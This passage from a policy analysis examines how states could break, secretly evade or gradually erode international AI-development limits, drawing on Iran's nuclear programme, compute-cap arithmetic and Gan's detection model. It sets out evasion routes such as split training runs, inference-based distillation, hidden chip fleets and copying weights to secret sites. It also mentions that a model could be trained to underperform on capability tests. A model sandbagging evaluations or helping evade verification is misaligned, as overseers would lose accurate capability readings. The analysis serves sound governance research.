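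Iran also stopped short of the most dangerous steps. According to a press report that Samore cites, the United States and Israel had informally agreed that 90% enrichment and work on a warhead would trigger a tougher plan. Samore expected the strategy to become harder to sustain if the talks stalled, especially if Iran began enriching small amounts of uranium to 90% in front of the inspectors.

Gambill had foreseen part of this in his 2015 Middle East Forum article. He pointed out that the parties could reimpose sanctions only through a United Nations resolution, which left no proportionate penalty for a small violation. He quoted the analyst Robert Satloff, who said there would be "no punishments for anything less than a capital crime". Gambill also expected Iran to exploit gaps in the deal. For instance, no clause forbade it from training technicians to reconnect its stored centrifuges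 quickly.

Later events support Gambill's point about the weakness of the response, but they provide less evidence about what Iran would have done if everyone else had kept to the deal. According to Samore, Iran made the required reductions until the United States left, and openly violated the deal only afterwards. An AI agreement could break down in the same order, with one party leaving and giving another a reason to start creeping.

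Every unanswered step also made the next response more dangerous. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) describes how this worked after the Hamas attack of October 2023 set off a regional war. By then Iran was only weeks from a bomb's worth of material, and American officials worried that a formal censure at the IAEA would lead Iran to expand its programme. Washington persuaded the Europeans to drop a censure in November 2023 and again in March 2024. Pressure could still have an effect. When Western governments privately signalled that they might take stronger action over Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%, Iran diluted some of it.

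### How the strategy ended

During 2024 Israel badly weakened Iran's allies Hamas and Hezbollah, and in October it destroyed Iran's best air defences. From about March of that year, American and Israeli intelligence saw Iranian scientists quietly doing computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgy of the kind a bomb needs. By early 2025 Iran was reportedly looking into a crude device it could build quickly. Because Iran did not announce the work, this was no longer creep-out in the narrow sense.

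Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing the enrichment plants. In February 2026 the two countries launched a larger campaign, which Brewer says aimed to topple the Iranian government.

Brewer concludes that the strategy failed spectacularly, and he blames many provocations over time rather than a final one. He also gives a good deal of weight to Iran being too weak by 2025 to threaten serious retaliation, and to the Trump administration allowing an Israeli attack that the Biden administration had discouraged. In his view, the programme was advanced enough to worry Iran's enemies but vulnerable enough that they were tempted to attack it. A large nuclear power that crept out of an AI agreement might worry its rivals just as much, but they would be far less tempted to attack.

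According to Zimmt, Iran had preferred gradual progress because it seemed safer than a dash for the bomb. Before the June war it could have produced weapons-grade uranium in less than two weeks, but its leader did not give the order. By Zimmt's account, even after the strikes Iran still has its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, at least several hundred advanced centrifuges and its trained scientists.

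Iranians disagree about the lesson. Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s he would support building a bomb. Others argue that Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, deters attack better than a bomb would. As of August 2026, Zimmt did not think the debate was settled.

He also cites the researcher Abdolrasool Divsallar, who lists conditions for nuclear deterrence. One is intelligence good enough to know which actions would make an enemy attack, and Divsallar thinks Iran lacked it. A creeping state needs the same knowledge. Six years without a decisive response could easily have persuaded Iran that its opponents would tolerate another step, even though their tolerance depended on who governed in Washington and how well Iran could defend itself.

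### A fixed compute limit loosens by itself

Uranium enriched to 60% was as close to weapons grade in 2025 as it had been in 2021. Because of algorithmic progress, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP has no such fixed meaning. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap permits what would originally have taken

cap × *r*ᵗ

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a given amount of compute will achieve what would have taken 27 times as much (3 × 3 × 3) with the original methods. If they become six times as efficient each year, the multiple is 216. A lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ or 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the original methods, without any party exceeding the limit.

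The table applies the formula to a range of rates. The fourth column shows how long it would take for a run at MIRI's ceiling to match the earlier example, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the original methods. The last column shows how low the ceiling would have to be after three years to keep capability where it started.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Worth of a fixed cap after 3 years | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP matches 5 × 10²⁶ | Ceiling needed after 3 years (FLOP) |
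|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Assumption of Scher and colleagues | 27× | 5.7 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6× | Illustration | 216× | 3.5 | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 10× | A possibility according to Epoch AI | 1,000× | 2.7 | 10²¹ |
| 16× | Low end of MIRI's catch-up estimate | 4,096× | 2.2 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 60× | High end of MIRI's catch-up estimate | 216,000× | 1.5 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to put many tests on one scale, so that AI systems can be compared even if they were never given the same test. Its estimates of the yearly gain are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

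MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much faster rate. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. It finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper thought a factor of 16 to 26 was reasonable for the training compute needed to reach a given test score, but too high as a measure of better algorithms. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason at greater length before they answer, so part of the saving in training compute may be offset by extra compute at inference.

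MIRI's figure also measures only catch-up progress, the speed at which developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. It gives some idea of how fast lawful small runs could match the large models that existed when an agreement began. It is much less informative about how fast those runs could surpass those models, so nobody should expect the last row of the table to hold for three years.

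Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why the estimates differ so much. Almost all the evidence suggests that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, but the data are thin and the statistical assumptions doubtful. Relaxing some of those assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. For an agreement, this uncertainty matters as much as the average. If negotiators planned for threefold annual progress and got tenfold, then after three years the compute allowed under their cap would be about 37 times as effective as they had expected.

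Progress would probably be slower under an agreement. The historical rates come from an industry that was spending more every year and testing its ideas on ever larger clusters. A University of Chicago team, whose work Epoch AI published, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. MIRI's evidence that about two-thirds of recent innovations came from small experiments does not contradict this, because the remaining third may account for most of the gain. A halt to large training runs would also leave small developers without stronger new models to imitate.

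Some sources of progress would continue, however. Epoch AI suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Developers could still improve their data by generating synthetic data, which counts as inference and would remain legal. If AI systems became good enough to do the research themselves, past rates of progress would not be a guide to future ones. Forethought expects measures based on computing power to become outdated in that case.

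### Capability that a training cap does not count

Developers who cannot increase pre-training will put their effort elsewhere. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by setting a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and each could still receive post-training up to that ceiling. The ceiling is only about 3% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, but post-training can add skills the original model lacked, and better methods let developers achieve more with the same compute each year.

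Inference is a larger gap. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or if it produces many answers and a checking program picks the best. If an operator replaces a single answer of 1,000 tokens with 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the model uses about a thousand times as much compute on the question, but its training compute does not change. People can also improve an old model with better prompts or with software that lets it use tools and correct its own work. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, and it names prompting as an example.

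Scher and colleagues describe reasoning models as an early sign that the link between training compute and capability may be weakening. They also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an old one is not doing dangerous work. Their draft mostly leaves inference alone because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement may already be out of date, since a year later Kokotajlo described AI systems that wrote much of the code at the leading companies.

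Distillation lets developers use inference in place of some training. A small model that learns from a large model's answers benefits from the large model's training, but only the small model's own training run counts towards the cap. A developer can also do this with a single model, by letting it use a lot of computing on each problem, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training the model to give such answers directly. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model. Each round of training could be small enough to stay under the limit, while most of the computing takes place as lawful inference.

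How far this can go is uncertain. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In other fields the model may learn its own mistakes. A developer could not hide it on declared chips, since inspectors would see a great deal of inference that served no customers. But a cap on training FLOP alone would not make this a violation, so inspectors would need a rule that did.

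### Disputed definitions, split runs and exemptions

A government that wants more than the limit allows can argue about what the limit means. Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps partly because they prevent such arguments, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But even that cap led to a dispute in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of having probably exceeded it. Many seismologists replied that the American estimates were too high because rock at the Soviet test site carried shock waves better than rock in Nevada.

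A developer could train an existing model in eleven runs, each just below 10²² FLOP, and together these would exceed the 10²³ FLOP ceiling for post-training, though none would need approval under MIRI's draft. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process" that optimises a model's parameters, including repeated self-play, so an inspector could argue that the eleven runs were one. The developer could reply that they were separate updates to a product, made weeks apart. The definition does not specify whether separate runs on the same model add up. A clearer definition could settle this, but somebody would then have to keep a complete training history for every copy of every model.

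The research rules leave more room for creep-out. The draft restricts methods that would "significantly" increase general capability or "dramatically" reduce the compute it requires, and it encourages work on specific applications such as drug discovery. A system for drug discovery might need to read scientific papers, write code and plan experiments. Its makers could truthfully call it a medical tool, even though it would be useful for almost any kind of research.

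Exemptions could widen in the same way. A government might obtain one for a medical model, then cite it as a precedent when asking for another in materials science. Each request could be reasonable, and the medicines or business lost by refusing it would be easy to see, while the risk from one more exemption would be small and hard to demonstrate.

The draft has the lesser penalties that Gambill found missing from the Iran deal. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions. But the council begins with only two members, the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. The penalties would therefore restrain small violations by every country except these two, which have the most computing power.

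### Revising the threshold under pressure

The parties can also lawfully weaken a limit by changing the number it sets. The Iran deal had such a change built in. From its tenth year, Iran could have gradually replaced old centrifuges with better ones. Samore estimates that at the end of year 15 its breakout time would have been a couple of months, roughly what it had been before the deal.

Under MIRI's draft, no single government could raise the ceiling, because the United States and China each hold a veto. But a government could threaten to withdraw unless the others agreed to raise it, and they might prefer a weaker agreement to none, much as the Europeans chose not to endanger the Vienna talks. If American and Chinese companies both complained about the cost, the two governments could raise the ceiling together, and the other members would have no vote.

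A company recently loosened one of its own limits, which allows a rough comparison. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its development of more capable models to safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

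That was not a treaty violation or really creep-out, because the policy was a voluntary commitment and the company announced the change and made it in a single rewrite. No other party had a right to object, whereas a state bound by MIRI's draft would need its main rival's consent for a similar change. But a developer that fears falling behind has a reason to loosen its limits, and governments would have the same reason if they suspected each other of cheating or if a country outside the agreement was catching up.

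### Creep-out and unplanned drift

Iran chose each of its steps, but much of the erosion described here could happen without any government intending it. Thousands of researchers publishing small improvements could make the compute allowed under a cap 27 times as effective, and a hospital that asks for an exemption usually wants a better medical model. It makes sense to call this unintended erosion "drift" and to keep "creep-out" for cases where a state wears the limit down on purpose.

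In practice, deliberate creep-out is hard to tell apart from drift. A government can benefit from drift by doing nothing, or speed it up by funding permitted research that happens to make training cheaper. Its intentions may become clearer when others propose to tighten the limit. If it vetoes the change, it has chosen to keep its advantage, though it may also be honestly concerned for its economy. The draft's presumption that unauthorised development aims at superintelligence does not help against a state that stays within the limits after they have become much less effective.

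Drift and deliberate violation also call for different responses. Punishing drift would be pointless, because nobody is at fault and the parties only need to update the rules, but doing only that after a deliberate violation would reward the violator. An agreement would work best with corrections that apply automatically whatever the cause, so that the parties do not have to prove intent before acting.

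### Lowering the thresholds

MIRI's draft lets the technical body lower its thresholds in response to progress. The body may test models trained within the limits to measure that progress. If a lawful run in the third year produces a model that only a forbidden run could have matched in the first, the threshold is too high. The director can lower it at once when delay would be dangerous, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it.

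A fixed limit weakens over time, so if a veto stops the council from lowering it, the limit keeps weakening. Negotiators could write a schedule of reductions into the agreement, so that a veto would leave the reductions in place. But they would have to choose the rate years in advance, from estimates that range from three to sixty. Too fast a rate would outlaw harmless work, and too slow a rate would still let the limit weaken.

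The tests are not fully reliable either. An evaluator may fail to find the prompt that brings out a model's best performance, and a developer that wanted to keep a high threshold could train its model to do badly on the tests. The results are therefore better evidence that a threshold is too high than that it is low enough.

Lower thresholds also become physically harder to enforce. With threefold annual progress, about 0.6 of one H100 could do after three years what 16 H100s do today. Inspectors would have to register single chips, and soon afterwards ordinary gaming computers. With sixfold annual progress, the ceiling for all training would have to fall over the same period to 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the level below which runs currently need no approval. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering the thresholds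 can therefore gain a few years, but it cannot keep up with fast progress indefinitely.

### Approving techniques and restricting research

The draft's second defence against erosion is the list of approved techniques for runs above 10²² FLOP. It would help most against a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress in one step. A threshold would adjust only after somebody had noticed the discovery's effects, while the list would keep a new method out of monitored runs from the start.

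The list would not keep an unapproved method out of runs below 10²² FLOP, where it does not apply and nobody checks. As the compute needed for a dangerous model fell, more of the important work would move below that threshold. Better data is a problem even in monitored runs. The draft counts methods of collecting and generating data as techniques, so inspectors could forbid a new one. But a developer could apply an approved method with more care, or pay experts for better examples, and get a stronger model from code that looked the same. If Epoch AI is right about the importance of data, the list would control the smaller part of progress.

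The list would also delay useful changes. A technique that made models safer or easier to understand would need approval too. Because American and Chinese inspectors must both sign off on each monitored run, either government could hold up the other's projects for unrelated reasons. Pressure to admit new techniques would build, and admitting them one at a time would be another way of eroding the limit.

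Of the three remedies, only restricting research is meant to slow algorithmic progress. The technical body could move the boundary between monitored and forbidden research as the field changed. An effective restriction might keep a fixed threshold useful for decades, whereas without any restriction the other two remedies would have to tighten every year.

Enforcement would have to reach far beyond the technical staff of the leading companies. Scher and colleagues estimate attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000, and say millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge. They suggest starting with publication and funding, because they think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Using money rather than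 punishment could also work for AI researchers if governments were willing to compete with what companies pay.

In the United States, the courts might object to a ban on AI research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to enforce this rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print the principle of the hydrogen bomb. The government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would affect many more people and much more ordinary work than the nuclear rule does.

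Scher and colleagues also cite American controls on cryptography, which the government treated as a military technology until 1996. Those controls slowed the spread of strong encryption for years. The government relaxed them in several steps as businesses came to need encryption for trade over the internet and programmers abroad wrote their own.

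## How detection, response time and the kind of limit change the choice

An open race, a hidden data centre and a slowly weakening limit look very different, but other governments can apply the same test to all three. They can still answer a violation in time if

detection delay + response time < time to a decisive gain

with everything measured from the start of the violation. Response time includes deciding what to do as well as doing it. The decisive gain is whatever the response is meant to prevent, such as a model that could disable a rival's defences. Nobody knows how much training that would take, so the right-hand side of the test is always a guess.

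### Applying the test to the three paths

In a breakout, the detection delay is close to zero because everyone sees the inspectors leave, so the result depends on how quickly the other parties can act. Suppose the racing state has a million H100-equivalents and needs 30 days to switch them to training, then 72 days for experiments and the final run. Its rivals have 102 days to respond, which is probably too short for sanctions to work but long enough for a strike. If the switch takes a weekend and the run two weeks, a coalition that needs three weeks to agree on a strike will be too late. The sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose would be quicker, because one rival could act without waiting for the others.

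Most of the danger in a sneak-out comes from the delay in detection. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a system that finds a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, wants chips to report on runs in progress and inspectors to have a fast way to demand access.

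The delay also depends on what the agreement forbids. A hidden fleet of 500,000 chips could finish a large run in about a month, but collecting the chips might take a year or more. If the agreement bans undeclared chips, as MIRI's draft does, the violation starts with the first hidden cluster, so inspectors also have the collection period to detect it. If the agreement limits only training, they have about a month.

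How fast and reliable detection must be is partly a political choice. Daley gives the example of the 1963 negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists did not set either number. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

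The response to creep-out can be delayed indefinitely because no single step forces anyone to decide. This is true even though creep-out should be the easiest path to respond to, since everyone can see the steps and the decisive gain may be years away. Iran first exceeded the 2015 limits six years before its enrichment plants were attacked.

The AI 2040 scenario gives an example of how this could happen with AI. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills while in use. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the plan, objects that it describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's data centres but has no procedure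 for settling a disagreement before that point. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the current situation, and invited suggestions for a better one.

The essay also compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. In AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree about whether a line of research is dangerous, and a government is unlikely to sacrifice its own data centres on that evidence. Daley's suggestion is more practical for small violations. The parties would define a significant breach in advance and attach graduated consequences to it, such as closer inspection or loss of access to each other's markets.

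### Gan's model of a secret advance

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the response-time test mathematically. He calls any secret advance a "breakout", but the country in his model still claims to comply, so its advance is a sneak-out in this report's terms.

In his main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months. They continue their safety research, and their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Catching up takes twice as long as the original gap because about 81% of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader therefore has a response window of 12 months to discover the cheating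 and restart its own research while still ahead.

The window for detecting a violation shrinks during the pause even though neither country's lawful AI improves. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause would therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts at the beginning. Catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough at the beginning of the pause but too slow a year later.

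Gan treats discoveries as random events. If inspectors make *m* findings a month on average while a violation continues, the chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*)

With 0.05 findings a month, the chance is 45% over 12 months and 26% over six.

Whether such a chance deters a government depends on how it values the outcomes. Gan gives mutual restraint a value of 2.5 to each country, an unanswered secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country that stays paused while its rival advances gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race. A cheat therefore stands to gain 0.7 if it succeeds and to lose 1.5 if it fails, so cheating stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. From the formula, this requires

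*m* ≥ 0.383 ÷ *w*

which is the condition for deterrence. A shorter window requires more findings a month.

The parties must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan sets its cost to each country at 27 × *m*. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint instead of racing, so the condition for participation is

*m* ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to the parties. The fourth column below shows the highest chance of detection they would pay for, calculated with Gan's formula. It has to be at least 32%.

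| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Best detection chance the parties would pay for | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 49% | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 43% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 38% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 33% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 27% | No |

A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. It might try because it valued the prize more than Gan assumes or doubted that inspectors would catch it. Cutting the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. Anyone who thinks a single secret superintelligence could kill everyone would want a far higher chance of detection than deterrence requires.

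The values of the outcomes are assumptions that depend on how much a country cares about survival and how much about controlling the result, and Gan says no evidence guides either number. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration, and it changes a great deal with the model's other inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start at all. If the leader needs one month to restart after a discovery, the agreement holds until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. In this example, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make governments hesitate longer.

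Deterrence also fails if the threat to restart isn't believable. In the main example, restarting is worth 1.0 to the country that discovers the cheating and waiting is worth 0.6, so it restarts. Gan also tries the AI Futures Project's much higher risk figures, which put the chance of catastrophe at 80% if a race begins at the start of the pause. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than join the race, and the follower would know it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. Greater fear of AI therefore does not necessarily make an agreement more stable.

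### What counts as losing, and what a secret programme can use

Gan's window closes when the follower passes the halted leader. That is the right moment if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use its better model to attack the leader's computer networks. The result is different if all that matters is who first builds AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader suspects nothing for the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's halted models. But it then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches the goal first, in month 39.6, so the follower's sneak-out would not be decisive on this measure.

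The model also assumes the follower can secretly resume its entire normal programme. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the follower relies so heavily on copying that its own research at the start equals what about 1.7% of the leader's compute could do. That is not far above the top of the AI Futures Project's range for a hidden Chinese fleet. But Gan assumes the secret programme's compute grows as fast as everything else. A hidden fleet cut off from new chips could not grow that way, and the window would then stop shrinking. The shrinking window is therefore mainly a reason to worry about secret work on declared chips, whose number would keep growing lawfully.

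His monitoring cost covers only resources, which may be modest. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and later add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. The secrets that inspectors learn may be a bigger problem. Daley points out that records of a training run can also show how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and how a company organises its research. A state that worries about this will hand over less data, and the other side will become less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement will then demand more intrusive inspections, which will make the state worry more about its secrets.

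Better analysis software may not help, because it lets inspectors deduce more secrets as well as detect more violations. Daley wants monitoring tools that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the tools collected. He says that whether such tools could work against a determined government is conjecture. If they don't, the true cost of monitoring could easily be double the cost of the equipment, which in Gan's example would rule out an agreement from the start.

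### Plan A, Plan S and a fixed training cap

Most discussion of the choice between limits has followed the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Besides Plan A, it sketches Plan S, a much longer halt, which it treats as a serious option and possibly a better one. Some readers want Plan S to include dismantling the chip supply. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the most advanced chip factories and their machines, and disperse the engineers who know how to rebuild them. MIRI's draft sets a fixed cap on training but leaves most chips running existing models.

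| Limit | Breakout | Sneak-out | Creep-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: compute grows under inspection while governments hold back software | Very fast once it starts, so the threat to destroy data centres has to prevent it | Hidden chips are a tiny share of the total; secret use of declared chips is more dangerous | Disputes over which new methods are safe enough |
| Plan S with the chip supply dismantled | Slow, because the state has to rebuild its chip industry | A small hidden fleet could be the largest in the world | Exemptions that preserve some chip-making for other purposes |
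| Fixed training cap | Fast, once operators have switched the chips to training | Even a small hidden run can go past what is lawful | Easiest here, because better methods loosen the cap without a violation |

Plan A makes hidden chips less useful by ensuring that lawful ones far outnumber them. Both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres that the other could audit, and Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment to take a year or two to develop. The "dry tinder" objection is that the race would be much faster if the agreement failed. This matters because, according to Friedman, the people who proposed the plan put the chance that it would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Forethought adds that the extra speed makes little difference to someone who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, but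 matters far more if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion.

Dismantling the supply has the opposite effect, because a state that wanted to race openly would first have to rebuild factories and the specialised machines inside them, and its rivals would probably have years to respond. But one argument against dismantling is that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A and might gain a lot under Plan S. Those chips would be about 0.05% of the chips in use at the start of 2029 under Plan A, but could be the largest AI fleet anywhere in a world without a chip industry. In the scenario used to make this argument, the talks on restarting AI research have stalled by 2040, while a hidden project has made its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient and is a few years from automating the research.

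The same 100,000 chips would take about as long to finish a training run with or without dismantling, so dismantling makes them more valuable mainly relative to what everyone else has. The chips would also wear out, and after dismantling their owner would have no robots or lawful data centres to take over.

A fixed cap leaves some of both dangers. A state can still use the chips that serve customers for an open race, as under Plan A, and a hidden project with modest resources can still overtake lawful developers, as under Plan S. The cap's main attraction is that inspectors can check a number instead of judging whether a method is dangerous, but this works only as long as the parties keep lowering the number.

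Some supporters of Plan A's inspections would use them mainly to restrict the number of chips and let software improve. One of them guesses that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that this kind of plan would answer the dry-tinder objection and be easier to enforce than the original.

Gan's results partly support it. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement he models would hold only until month 10.9, so slower growth in chips should make it last longer. But in his model, halving the speed at which ideas reach the follower adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time at the start of a pause, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3. Plan A's published research would therefore help a follower that had decided to cheat.

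### Leaders, followers and small states

A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring. Daley thinks an arrangement for mutual warning is most plausible when neither side can count on keeping a lead. The essay on Plan A doubts that China would see itself as losing and in need of a deal. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. The scenario's author replied that whichever country was falling behind would have more reason to want an agreement.

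The leader also has more resources for cheating, since it has the best methods and usually the most chips. Gan's main example leaves out this problem by assuming that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that response time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement holds only until month 12.4.

In Gan's model, an agreement is harder between two equal powers because they have less time, although the United States and the Soviet Union found agreement easier once each could destroy the other. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement between them is possible at the standard monitoring cost, though one could begin at half that cost. If both countries have the same capability, any secret advance puts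 the cheat ahead immediately, so an agreement depends on how large a decisive lead has to be. The agreement can't start if six months of full-speed progress is enough, but it holds until month 12.4 if 12 months of progress is needed.

Unequal prospects in an open race also matter. If the leader would probably do better, the follower has less to gain from restraint compared with a successful secret advance. When Gan raises the leader's share of control after a race from 50% to 55%, the agreement ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. The leader could therefore benefit from giving the follower better terms.

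A small state would struggle to get the chips for a race. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could stop almost any outsider from making state-of-the-art AI chips. Outsiders could still research methods that need fewer chips, but the team thinks a state with little compute would take many years to cancel the coalition's advantage that way.

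Small states may matter more as hosts, because a member could move forbidden research to a country outside the agreement. A few experienced researchers who emigrated there could also speed up that country's work considerably. MIRI's draft would therefore forbid members and their citizens from funding, teaching or equipping such research anywhere. It would offer states access to the coalition's computers for approved uses if they joined, and threaten outsiders who moved towards superintelligence with the same escalating responses that members would face. The team cites North Korea as a precedent for this pressure, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured severe sanctions and still acquired nuclear weapons.

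### Combined routes

A government that plans to leave openly can do some of the work in secret first. Suppose an AI race takes 100 days, with 40 days to restart research and test new methods, 30 to switch the chips and 30 for the final run. Rivals that need 60 days to respond could stop it. If the government has already tested its methods in secret and prepared the switch to take five days, the race takes 35 days after the exit and its rivals respond too late. This preparation needs far fewer chips than a complete covert project. It is also harder to condemn, because having the code for a large training run does not prove that a government intends to start it.

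A state can also return to secrecy once the race has begun. Samore expected Iran to move its weapons-grade uranium to secret locations as quickly as it could, before anyone bombed the plant. An AI developer could do the same with a model's weights much more easily, by copying them to several protected sites throughout the training run.

Creep-out can make a later breakout or sneak-out easier. Samore doubted that the United States and its allies would tolerate even an inspected stock of 90% enriched uranium, because Iran could quickly divert it. In AI, a government could obtain exemptions for larger and larger training runs, then leave the agreement with a team that had recently worked on them. It could also gradually reduce inspectors' access, as Iran did, so that a later secret project would take longer to detect.

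In Gan's model, a follower that complies for two years and then starts a secret programme catches up in less than half the time it would have needed at the beginning. To counter this, Gan suggests tightening detection standards over time or scheduling an earlier restart. He also suggests that the agreement require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes restraint safer and therefore more valuable, and in his example the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

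### Samore's ranking for Iran

Samore ranked creep-out first for Iran because he judged that Iran could not keep a sneak-out secret or risk a breakout. His ranking is a useful benchmark because it covers all three paths for the same country, but only some of his reasons apply to AI.

Breakout was unattractive partly because inspectors would notice it quickly. The same applies to AI if inspectors have continuous access to the chips. Iran was already developing groups of centrifuges that could switch rapidly between enrichment levels, which would leave inspectors less time to detect a change. AI chips can switch rapidly between uses without any special development.

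His other main reason was the window of vulnerability. An AI race has one too, but it could last weeks instead of a year or two, and it threatens small states more than the United States or China. Iran would have needed a few more months to build a second bomb, but a state can copy a finished AI model immediately and run as many copies as its chips allow.

Samore's case against sneak-out depended heavily on how thoroughly foreign agents had penetrated Iran's programme. Informants may be harder to recruit in Washington or Beijing than in Tehran. Spies would have time to find a large hidden data centre, as they did with a secret enrichment plant, but not to detect a short training run on declared chips.

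Creep-out suited Iran partly because Iran could bargain by offering to reverse its steps. A state creeping past AI limits would have less to bargain with, since it could give up extra chips but not a model or a better training method. But it would face no clear line like 90% enrichment, and if lawful research weakens the limit, there may be no step for anyone to protest.
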